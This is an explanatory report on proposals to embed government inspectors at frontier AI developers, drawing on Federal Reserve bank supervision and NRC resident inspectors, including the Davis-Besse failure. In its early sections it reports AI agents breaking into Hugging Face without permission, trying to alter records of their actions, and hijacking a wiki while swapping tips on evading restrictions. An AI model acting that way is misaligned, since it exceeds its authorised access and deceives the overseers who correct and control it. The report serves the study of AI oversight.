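# Embedded government inspectors at frontier AI developers

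## What is an embedded government inspector?

An embedded government inspector is a government employee with standing access to a company's people, systems and records. The best-known examples work at large banks and nuclear power plants. Since 2025, several authors have proposed the same arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of December 2026, no government has announced that it has an inspector at a frontier developer.

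Private organisations have started similar work at Anthropic, with the company's agreement. Their staff are usually called embedded evaluators. No law obliges the company to admit them or to let them stay.

### What happens before a release

A frontier model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. During a training run, the developer's computers adjust those numbers repeatedly, first to make the model predict text well, and later to make it complete tasks and follow instructions. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff. Engineers then test the model, train it further, add safeguards and decide whether to offer it to the public.

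By that point the developer may already be using the model, because developers use new models inside the company first, a practice known as internal deployment. Much of the work consists of writing code and running experiments for the next model. Chan and colleagues report, from Anthropic's own figures, that AI's share of approved code at the company rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. The public may not know how good the internal models are. Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, notes that a week after users first got GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it was already using an even better model internally.

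Much of the danger therefore comes before any release. A thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist. A model with undetected faults could pass them on to the successor it helps to build. The clearest case so far is the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. It happened during internal testing, with no customers involved. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

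Some of the most important decisions are also hard to tie to any single model. They include how a team sets up a training run, which tasks it rewards, and how much it lets an AI system do unwatched. This is one reason Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the law should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or their uses.

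### Supervision, with or without a desk

The legal idea behind embedding is supervision. Peter Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision by the information-gathering powers and significant discretion that a government grants its staff. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's shorter version of the argument, explains that supervisors can read internal documents and risk assessments, observe meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data, all without opening a formal investigation. They then use their own judgement about how to respond. They might give informal advice, require a change, delay a launch or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

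Each power is of limited use without the other. In a later essay that builds on Wills, Michael Bennett points out that a right to demand any document means little unless the supervisor may also choose which documents to demand. A supervisor who finds a danger also needs the power to act on it. Suppose a developer reports that its new model gave no useful help with biological weapons. An inspector who only enforces fixed rules would check that the developer had run the required test. A supervisor could ask for the logs, question the engineers, try to reproduce the result, and delay the launch if they could not.

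In practice, supervisors usually start by asking whether the company has a sound process for finding and managing its own risks, rather than with the test itself. They leave the responsibility for those risks with the company. They investigate further when a question is especially important, or when the company's account looks thin or misleading.

Bennett adds two features to Wills's definition. The first is that supervision should be continuous, which is a matter of degree. Supervisors receive frequent reports, use software to monitor some data streams, ask unscheduled questions, meet regularly with everyone from board members to specialists, and occasionally examine one subject in depth. The second is dedication, meaning that a team stays with one company long enough to learn its technology, its culture and who its key people are. Both sides know they will keep dealing with each other,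 so each has a reason to behave reasonably.

In a scenario from the advocacy group ARI, a fictional AI company called Unicorn must accept a federal team of 10 to 12 people under an "examiner-in-charge". The team stays at the company rather than leaving after a few days as auditors would. It is modeled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks.

Standing access makes such a team embedded, whether or not it works in the company's building. A desk there would mean little without the right to read the logs. Resident inspectors, who work at the site they inspect, make sense at nuclear plants because so much of what can go wrong there is physical. Financial supervisors can do almost all of their work remotely. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, tends to post staff at bank offices, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI to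 resemble finance, with one exception. Supervisors who need to examine a model's inner workings should do so on the company's premises, so that there is no second copy of the weights to steal.

### What reports, tests and audits miss

Governments already use some tools that are cheaper than embedded inspectors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks. Anyone can read these documents and use them to compare companies.

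The problem with these reports is that the company writes them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes of his company's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reasonably treats that sentence as the most telling in Amodei's essay. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI in research poorly or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

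A duty to report incidents helps only if the company decides that an incident falls under it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but the scope of that duty is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites this uncertainty as a possible reason why OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case, in which researchers found that OpenAI had kept quiet about agents that hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and swapped tips there on evading restrictions. An inspector with access to internal incident records might have learned about such events at the time.

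Testing before release lets outsiders examine the model itself instead of a description of it, and they may find a dangerous capability before the public has access to it. But by then the company may have relied on the model internally for some time, and testers can learn little from the model's answers about the choices that went into training it. A government could instead require the test before internal deployment, which Chan and colleagues suggest as one option. That would partly solve the problem, but the test still wouldn't show what the company does with the model after it passes.

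An audit can examine a company's practices more deeply than a test of one model can. Bank examinations, for example, have a rigid structure that makes it difficult to cut corners, as the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) observed, but they also take a great deal of labour and leave supervisors little room to adjust their response to the seriousness of an issue. For AI, the bigger problem is timing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of AI, notes that "an audit arrives after the training run". If a training run takes three months and the auditors come once a year, a developer could complete a run between visits and have the model working on its successor before the auditors return.

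The other tools are still useful. The Systemic Risk Centre recommended that bank supervisors combine automated checks for routine matters, continuous monitoring for intermediate risks and full examinations for the highest risks. An embedded team at an AI developer would likewise rely on reports, tests and audits for much of its information. The team would add to these by noticing what happened between them and asking about it.

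### From Wills to Amodei

In the 2025 paper, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve it. Wills argues that frontier developers meet this test because the technology changes too fast for rigid rules and many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so a government needs a way to learn without committing itself too early. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. At first, the supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practice from one developer to another, but they could supervise more strictly if evidence of danger appeared.

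Bennett's essay took up this argument, asking why dedicated teams provide full, continuous supervision in banking and nuclear power but hardly anywhere else. The idea reached a much larger audience on 12 September 2026, when Amodei, the head of a frontier developer, endorsed a version of it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He had changed his mind because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and because of the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in that incident could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

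Embedded evaluators were the first step of a three-step plan; the other two concerned coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments worldwide. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Without a check like this, no company could be sure that its rivals were slowing down. Anthropic immediately committed to the step and called on governments to require it of other developers. Nolan reported that Anthropic's evaluators would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part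 2* had made them one of five principles for legislation.

Amodei cites bank supervisors as the precedent, but they are public officials with legal powers, whereas the evaluators he has in mind come from private organisations such as METR, a research group that tests AI models. *Who Can Say No?* identifies three things that make bank supervision work and that Anthropic's plan leaves out. Supervisors do not depend on the bank's goodwill for their pay. They have a known series of escalating responses, from a question to a warning to an order. They also have the power to act at the final step, for example by freezing a product. Under Wills's definition, Amodei's evaluators would have much of the information but very little of the discretion, apart from the freedom to publish.

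Not everyone regards this as a defect. Leicht prefers private evaluators to government staff, while Chan and colleagues leave room for either.

### The case for embedding, and the doubts

Bennett gives the fullest case for embedding inspectors. Companies learn to satisfy fixed reporting rules while ignoring their purpose, and it is harder to prepare for a supervisor who may ask for anything. Frontier developers are also large, complex organisations that poorly understand their own central technology, so outsiders need a long time to understand them. Conditions change quickly and on no reliable schedule. A dedicated team is expensive, but Bennett counts only three to six US companies at the frontier, and the possible harm is large enough to justify the cost.

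The last two points seem the strongest, because the Hugging Face incident and the short list of companies support the facts about AI that they rest on. The first is weaker. Finance has a long history of firms gaming their regulators, and Bennett is unsure whether AI shares whatever makes the problem so acute there. Bennett also warns that banks and nuclear plants may have close supervision as much for political reasons as for good ones. The number of companies could also grow if frontier capabilities become cheaper to reproduce.

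Wills and Bennett raise most of the main doubts themselves:

- Supervisors may drift towards serving the company's interests instead of the public's, which is known as regulatory capture, especially if the company can offer them much higher salaries.
- Officials with wide discretion may use it arbitrarily, or so zealously that they hold back useful work.
- Inspectors who know a developer's secrets become a target for hackers and spies.
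- Their remit may spread to other concerns about AI until the gravest risks no longer get enough attention.
- Employees can still keep things from an inspector by talking in private, and the inspector depends on the company to sort an enormous mass of information.
- Nobody has an agreed measure of how safe a model is, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

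Bennett argues that every other form of regulation is more vulnerable to concealment, but accepts that close supervision makes regulatory capture worse.

### The position in December 2026

No public source describes a government inspector with standing access to a frontier developer. Six companies have promised the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledges are voluntary and do not include government inspectors, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

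The US government has a body that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the Commerce Department, but it cannot staff permanent teams at several companies. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed that officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

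Leicht asserts that the Chinese Communist Party embeds people across most of China's industry, but these are political officials, and Leicht does not describe them as inspecting the safety of AI models. In the United States, Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of a new White House process with AI developers remained confidential. It is therefore possible that the US government has embedded inspectors without announcing it, though nobody has reported this.

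## How do bank supervisors work inside a bank?

Most proposals for embedded inspectors at AI developers borrow from how the United States supervises its largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own them. Both agencies therefore supervise a group such as JPMorgan Chase.

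*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed public account of supervisors' daily work. Its six authors worked at the New York Fed, one of the 12 regional Reserve Banks that carry out supervision for the Fed's board in Washington. They interviewed New York Fed supervisors and used internal records of staff hours. The paper describes what supervisors do, without judging how well it works, and most of its figures date from 2014.

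### Legal rights and funding

Federal law lets an OCC examiner look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Fed's main powers over holding companies come from the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which authorises it to collect information and issue orders. In practice, its teams may ask for any report or data the company produces.

Eisenbach and colleagues explain that the way the Fed monitors companies and makes them correct weaknesses rests partly on statute and partly on regulation and accepted practice. This lets supervisors adapt, but it also lets new leaders change a great deal without asking Congress.

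Banks pay for most of their own supervision. The OCC charges fees to the banks it supervises and does not depend on an annual budget from Congress. The Fed has its own income, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also requires it to charge the largest companies for the cost of supervising them. These fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot punish a tough examiner by withholding them.

### Who is on the team

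In early 2016, the Fed classed 16 financial companies as the largest and most complex it supervised. The New York Fed supervised 12 of them, including Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, and gave each its own team. Based on hours worked in 2014, the teams had 8 to 21 members and averaged 12. Risk specialists from other departments added about 9 more per company, so a typical company had about 20 people working on it. ARI's fictional team of 10 to 12 people at an AI company is therefore about the size of an average New York Fed team without the specialists.

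A senior supervisory officer leads each team, and a deputy runs it day to day. The other members divide responsibility for the company as follows.

| Role | What they follow | Whom they usually meet |
|---|---|---|
| Senior supervisory officer | The whole programme for the company | Chief executive and board |
| Financial analysts | Earnings, capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that sell quickly) | Chief financial officer |
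| Business line specialists | Strategy and results of each main business | Heads of those businesses |
| Corporate function specialists | Governance, pay incentives, plans for a crisis, progress on earlier findings | Chief operating officer |
| Risk specialists | Credit, market, liquidity and operational risks, among others | Internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff |

Until 2011, the risk specialists moved from company to company, one project at a time. The New York Fed then reorganised and made them long-term team members, because the 2008 financial crisis had shown that supervisors needed to understand how a company made its money as well as how it controlled its risks. The share of risk staff who spent at least two-thirds of their time on a single company then rose from under 5% to over 30%.

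The Fed limits team members to five years at one company, partly to keep them from adopting the company's point of view. Team leaders in New York have moved on after an average of 2.3 years. That is little time to learn an institution as complicated as Citigroup, and it somewhat weakens the argument that dedicated teams build deep knowledge of one company.

### A year at one bank

The year begins with an assessment of the bank's main risks. The senior supervisory officer uses it to write a supervision plan, which lists the subjects the team will study in depth and those it will only watch. A committee of officials from across the Fed sets the final priorities and discusses the plan with the team twice a year. The bank never sees the plan. The team often doesn't have time for everything worth doing, and a good plan leaves some hours free for surprises.

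Most of the work after that is routine monitoring. The bank sends daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its results, risks and internal controls, and gives the team access to its internal reporting systems. Supervisors pay particular attention to what the bank writes for its own executives and directors, because it shows what the decision-makers knew. There is too much material to study all of it closely, so supervisors look mainly for changes.

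Supervisors also meet the bank's managers regularly. Some meetings have a fixed agenda, while in others, managers can raise whatever they think is important. A supervisor might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" Supervisors often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem.

When something looks wrong, or when the team finds that it does not understand part of the business, it can open a formal examination. The team typically:

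- sends the bank a letter announcing the examination and requesting information;
- writes a memo setting out the questions and how it will answer them;
- holds meetings, analyses data and tests individual transactions where necessary;
- presents its conclusions to the bank in person, and then in a written report.

Managers at the Fed review each stage of a formal examination. This makes examinations slow, and teams often prefer a less formal project that can involve the same meetings, data requests and tests. In 2014, formal examinations of single companies took up the equivalent of 25 full-time staff across New York's largest companies, while routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took up 113.

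About half of the teams' work involved more than one company. In a horizontal review, supervisors examine the same issue at several banks at once. The biggest, an annual review of how banks plan their capital, covered 33 companies in 2016, and the Fed could restrict a company's dividends if it objected to the plan. Specialists from different teams also met weekly to share what they had learned. Banks can't make these comparisons themselves because they don't see their rivals' internal records. The same is largely true of AI developers. Wills hoped supervisors would spread good safety practice between developers, and horizontal reviews are the obvious way to do it.

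Once a year, the team combines its findings into a proposed rating. At the time of the New York study, ratings ran from 1 (the strongest) to 5, with separate marks for areas such as risk management and financial condition. The Fed committee decided the ratings of all the largest companies together to keep the standard consistent. A poor rating could stop a company from merging or opening branches.

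When the team finds a weakness, it writes to the board of directors or a board committee without waiting for the rating. The letter describes the problem and sets a deadline for fixing it. This kind of finding is usually called a "matter requiring attention", and there is a more urgent version for serious problems. Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest companies supervised by the New York Fed received about 1,500 findings of these two kinds, but only about 20 formal actions. The Fed usually publishes formal actions but keeps the findings confidential, so the public saw almost nothing of what the supervisors had objected to.

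Banks were slow to fix the problems that supervisors found. The ordinary findings that the Fed closed during this period had been open for an average of 1.4 years. Another 660 were still open at the end of the period and had been open for an average of 1.7 years. Some of these problems required new computer systems or a reorganisation, so a year or two may have been reasonable. That would be a long time at a frontier developer, which could finish several three-month training runs in the same period.

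### Why supervisors judge the bank's own controls

A team of 20 cannot recheck the work of a bank with tens or hundreds of thousands of employees, so the Fed concentrates on the bank's own risk controls. Good controls also give the bank a better chance of coping with a shock that neither it nor its supervisors predicted.

The Fed relies only partly on a bank's own controls. It also assesses for itself whether each company has enough capital and liquidity, and its analysts study large, detailed datasets, such as the amounts that trading partners owe to the major derivatives dealers. Teams examine individual loans or trades more selectively, usually to test whether the bank follows its own policies in an area that already worries them.

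Supervisors who judge a bank's controls may end up judging its paperwork. A bank can have excellent written procedures and still make terrible loans. The Fed's current leaders think their examiners had made this mistake, and they have used that argument to justify large changes since 2025.

### On site or off site

The Fed's teams used to work at the banks, usually in a separate area that the bank provided. In the ten years before 2014, the New York teams spent roughly 90% of their hours there. By 2014 the share had fallen to about 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams permanently into its own building. Eisenbach and colleagues give several reasons for the change: supervisors could now reach a bank's systems remotely, they could share information more easily if they sat together, and some distance from the bank would help keep them independent.

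The OCC's resident teams can see managers at short notice more easily than the Fed's teams or Britain's mainly off-site supervisors. All three have extensive rights to information and meet the banks' managers regularly, which narrows the difference. The Fed probably lost some casual conversation when its teams moved out of the banks. That loss may matter more at an AI developer, where a worried researcher might mention something in a corridor that would never appear in a report. But the New York Fed's teams kept their access to the banks' systems and executives after they left, so a government could reasonably start with access rights at an AI developer and decide later whether to station inspectors there.

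### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

The Fed has spent heavily on the assumption that supervision works. According to Lucca and Townsend, its supervisory staff grew by about 50% from before the financial crisis to about 4,500 people in 2015, a fifth of all Fed employees. They combined records of supervisors' hours with an economic model to study how the Fed divides those hours among banks. The effect of supervision is hard to measure directly because supervisors spend more time on banks that already look risky, so a simple comparison could make supervision seem to cause trouble.

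Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, who helped write the New York study, got around this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). Supervisors give extra attention to the biggest banks in each Fed district, even when those banks are no larger than lower-ranked banks in another district. The economists compared these top-ranked banks with similar ones elsewhere. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they suffered less when the whole industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

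Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied what happens when supervision suddenly weakens. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its staff did not go. The institutions it supervised then grew faster and made riskier loans than those in other districts, and more of them failed.

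Together these studies are good evidence that the amount of supervision matters. They are weaker evidence for embedding, because neither separates the value of a dedicated team from the value of more examiner hours. The first method also provides little evidence about the largest banks, because no similar bank ranks lower in another district to serve as a comparison. The teams that AI proposals would copy are at these largest banks.

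### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Fed has been changing this model since 2025, under Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. She wants examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks", those that could seriously damage a bank's finances, and to spend less time on procedures and documents. The Fed published her new principles for examiners in November 2025, and she said they sharpened the focus of supervision without narrowing it (Federal Reserve, 2025).

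A fuller version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), followed in April 2026. It tells Fed staff not to assume that past practices should continue. To issue a finding on safety grounds, staff must now determine that a weakness has done significant harm to the bank's financial condition, or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank did not correct it in time. They also need enough evidence to make their estimate plausible. For lesser problems, they may offer only non-binding observations. If a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally make only an observation.

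Several of the new instructions reverse practices that the New York study described:

- Supervisors used to ask whether a repair would last before they closed a finding. Guynn and Williams tell them not to test this, and to issue a new finding if the repair fails.
- Supervisors sometimes tested repairs for themselves. They must now rely on the bank's internal auditors unless the auditors are ineffective or have not checked the repair.
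- Horizontal reviews of the largest banks took up much of the teams' time. They now need special approval from a senior official, who must decide that the benefits outweigh the costs.

Guynn and Williams also direct Fed staff to rely on examinations by a bank's main supervisor, often the OCC, wherever reasonably possible. They encourage banks to report Fed staff who do not follow the principles. Some of this is sensible, including a requirement to describe each weakness in plain language. But the higher bar for findings would be hard to transfer to AI because it depends on how likely a loss is and how large it would be, and nobody can yet estimate either reliably for a model that might help build its own successor. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) added guidance on further issues in September.

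The Fed's board also voted 5–1 in November 2025 to change how it rates large banks. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reported that ratings then improved and that supervisors closed or downgraded a number of findings to match the new principles. The higher ratings don't show whether the banks became safer, because the Fed had changed the standard.

Bowman planned to cut the Fed's supervision and regulation division by about 30%, from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's Bowman moves to reduce bank-supervision unit by about 30%* (2025). The cuts are less drastic for the teams at banks, because that division sets policy in Washington and most of the Fed's supervisors work for the Reserve Banks.

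A plan that Bowman announced on 6 October 2026 would affect the Reserve Banks much more. The Fed will group their supervision into five regions, each with one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). It also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. Examiners will still work for their local Reserve Banks, but those banks' presidents will have different oversight duties, according to a Chinese-language report by 杨, *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman*. Bowman also wants fewer committees like the one that approves ratings and priorities for the largest banks. She argued that they delay decisions and let officials avoid responsibility. She cited a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, in which investigators found that Fed examiners had been slow to act on risks they had already identified.

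## What do nuclear and aviation inspection show?

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft makers to do much of its checking. Both arrangements have failed badly at least once, and investigators have published detailed accounts of why.

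### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC first tried resident inspectors in 1974. *Is It Working*, an early report by Congress's auditors, describes two inspectors posted where they could cover four reactor sites between them. After a study in 1977, the commissioners approved the idea and began sending resident inspectors to 20 sites. The NRC dates the full programme from 1978, a year before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The agency wanted to know more about conditions at the plants, check the plant staff's work directly, and respond better to emergencies.

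Each nuclear plant now has at least two resident inspectors. According to the NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other agencies from about late 2024, the resident programme employed 119 inspectors at 57 locations, roughly 4% of the agency's staff.

On an ordinary day, a resident visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook, walks through parts of the plant, and watches tests or repairs of important equipment. Residents also check the company's records of faults to see whether it has fixed them. They ask employees about safety concerns and receive allegations from them. Residents do some inspections at night or at weekends. If there is an incident, they give the agency its first assessment. NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* explains that their findings go into public quarterly reports. Most of the Federal Reserve's findings about banks are not public.

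The NRC's rules require a nuclear company to provide an on-site office, with heat, light and cleaning, where nobody can watch or overhear the inspector. The rules, as published on FindLaw, suggest about 250 square feet. The company must also give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. Amodei promised Anthropic's evaluators similar access, but Anthropic could withdraw it, which a nuclear company cannot do.

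Most residents have a degree in engineering or science. Some come from the US Navy's nuclear programme or the industry, and others straight from college. They train with experienced inspectors and at a technical centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and then a board of at least three people examines them. They take refresher courses on their type of reactor every three years. Their training has not always matched their posting. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a critic's account, describes a recruit who did very well in the course on one of the two main American reactor types, but whom the agency then sent to a plant of the other type.

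Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC discourages them from attending social events with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships. It also limits how many years they can spend at one site, to keep them objective.

### How a finding leads to more inspection

When an inspector finds a fault that is more than minor, the NRC estimates how far it reduced the plant's margin of safety and gives the fault a colour. Green means very low significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high, according to Power Magazine. Anything above green leads to extra inspections.

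The agency combines these grades with figures that the companies report themselves, such as the number of unplanned changes in power. According to NRC's *Action Matrix*, the results place each reactor in one of five categories. Reactors in the best category receive only the baseline inspections that every plant gets, and those in lower categories receive progressively more attention. In the 2025 assessments, 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the best category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

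This system is more predictable than a bank supervisor's judgement, and a company can see why it is getting more inspections. Like the Fed's new bar for findings, it depends on estimates of how likely harm is, which would make it hard to copy for AI. The nuclear estimates draw on more than 4,000 reactor-years of experience, according to Power Magazine. Grading can also be slow. In 2021 guidance, the NRC aimed to settle a finding's grade within 255 days of identifying it, which would be too slow for a frontier developer.

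### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Some of the water had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at that spot. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure and had started to bulge.

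*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the fuel would probably have melted if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way.

The corrosion had gone on for at least four years. NRC residents worked at the plant throughout, and they knew about several signs of it:

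- Unexplained leakage from the cooling system rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. The company repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the leakage then settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, still several times the old level. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon, so its staff did not pursue the difference.
- Boric acid fouled the air coolers in the reactor building. Staff had seldom needed to clean them before 1998, but cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
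- Filters in the radiation monitors clogged with rust, a sign that steel somewhere in the building was corroding. Inspection reports in 1999 noted this and called it a "distraction to plant personnel".

The best opportunity came in April 2000, when the company shut the reactor down to refuel it. A company record included photographs and a description of reddish-brown deposits on the lid, with one quantity estimated at 15 gallons. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that the senior resident knew of boric acid on the lid but did not follow up or tell his supervisor. He remembered white crystals and assumed the company would deal with them. A company official told investigators he had shown one of the residents the photographs. That resident did not remember them, but told GAO they would not have worried him at the time.

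The residents lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in this kind of corrosion. Tests had shown that leaking boric acid could corrode steel at about four inches a year, but few people at the NRC knew about those tests. GAO found that the residents' observations did not reach the specialists who might have recognised the danger. NRC officials said that even if the observations had reached those specialists, the agency would have acted only if it considered the signs a significant safety concern.

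The inspectors were also short of time. For about a year from November 1998, when the signs were multiplying, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at similar sites in the region. The regional office considered Davis-Besse a good performer and was busy with plants it thought were in worse condition. Under the colour-coded ratings that began in 2000, the plant received only green until the company found the hole.

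The company made things worse by misleading the agency. In 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks at a similar plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to check their lids by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until a shutdown planned for the spring. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but then accepted a compromise date in February. The NRC's own estimate of the risk, which GAO's consultants thought too low, was still above the level it normally accepted.

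In presentations to the NRC, the company used still pictures in which the tubes looked clear enough to inspect. It did not show the source video, which also revealed large deposits near the centre of the lid. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. The NRC (2006) also fined the company $5.45 million, then the largest in the agency's history.

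The task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC, the company and the wider industry for failing to learn from earlier leaks, the company for neglecting safety, and the NRC for failing to put together what it already knew. GAO thought the NRC still had no good way to detect when attitudes to safety at a plant were getting worse, and recommended that it develop one. The NRC refused, saying this would involve it in managing the plant. It later found that the company had put production before safety, which the agency's inspections had not been designed to detect. Bank supervisors routinely examine management, and Davis-Besse is a good reason for AI inspectors to do the same.

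The clearest lesson for AI is that an inspector can be on site with full access and still not understand what they are seeing. An inspector at a frontier developer might notice that an agent keeps retrying a blocked connection, or that scores on one test have jumped without explanation. Engineers might offer a plausible reason each time, as the staff at Davis-Besse did. The inspector would need enough training to question that reason, or a quick way to reach a specialist who could. Horizontal reviews would also help, since inspectors at other developers may have seen the same thing.

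The leak at Davis-Besse was always below the limit, but it had roughly tripled and nobody could explain it. An inspector at an AI developer could miss a similar warning by checking only whether a model had crossed a threshold in the developer's safety framework. The video also suggests that inspectors should ask for the original evidence when a company offers a selection from it. At an AI developer, that would usually mean complete logs.

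Resident inspectors can still be useful. The residents had gathered much of the evidence the agency needed, and an agency that relied on annual visits would probably have gathered less. One famous failure is also a poor measure of the whole programme, because failures are easier to document than the accidents that inspectors prevent.

### Vacancies and cuts since 2025

The NRC has trouble filling these jobs, even though it offers a special pay scale and bonuses for staying or relocating. An NRC manager reported that nine resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2024 (Aird, 2025) and seven did in 2025 (Aird, 2026). An NRC list of staff on leave under the government's deferred resignation programme in 2025 included six senior residents. In June 2025, during a hiring freeze, the NRC had to make an exception to advertise senior resident jobs at seven sites.

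Resident inspector jobs are hard to fill partly because residents have to move house when their time at a plant runs out. In 1997 the limit on a posting was five years, and the NRC (1997) was planning to try seven. Hanson (2025), then a commissioner, argued that the seven-year limit made the jobs hard to fill. The commission raised it to ten years in September 2025 (Safford, 2025). To have enough inspectors, the agency has accepted a greater risk that they will grow too close to the company they inspect.

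A larger change followed on 25 March 2026, when the commissioners voted to scale back the programme. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total cut in baseline inspection hours at 38%. That figure includes cuts made in 2025 and cuts proposed for security inspections. Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The agency will document fewer findings of very low significance and inspect remotely where documents and interviews are enough.

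The NRC dropped five of the residents' inspection procedures and moved their most important parts into others (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). Residents will take over some work from regional specialists and will need training for it (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). A team of engineers will inspect each plant every three years instead of every year. The cuts are part of a reorganisation pushed by the Trump administration that also strengthens the licensing of new reactor designs (Camacho, *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, 2026).

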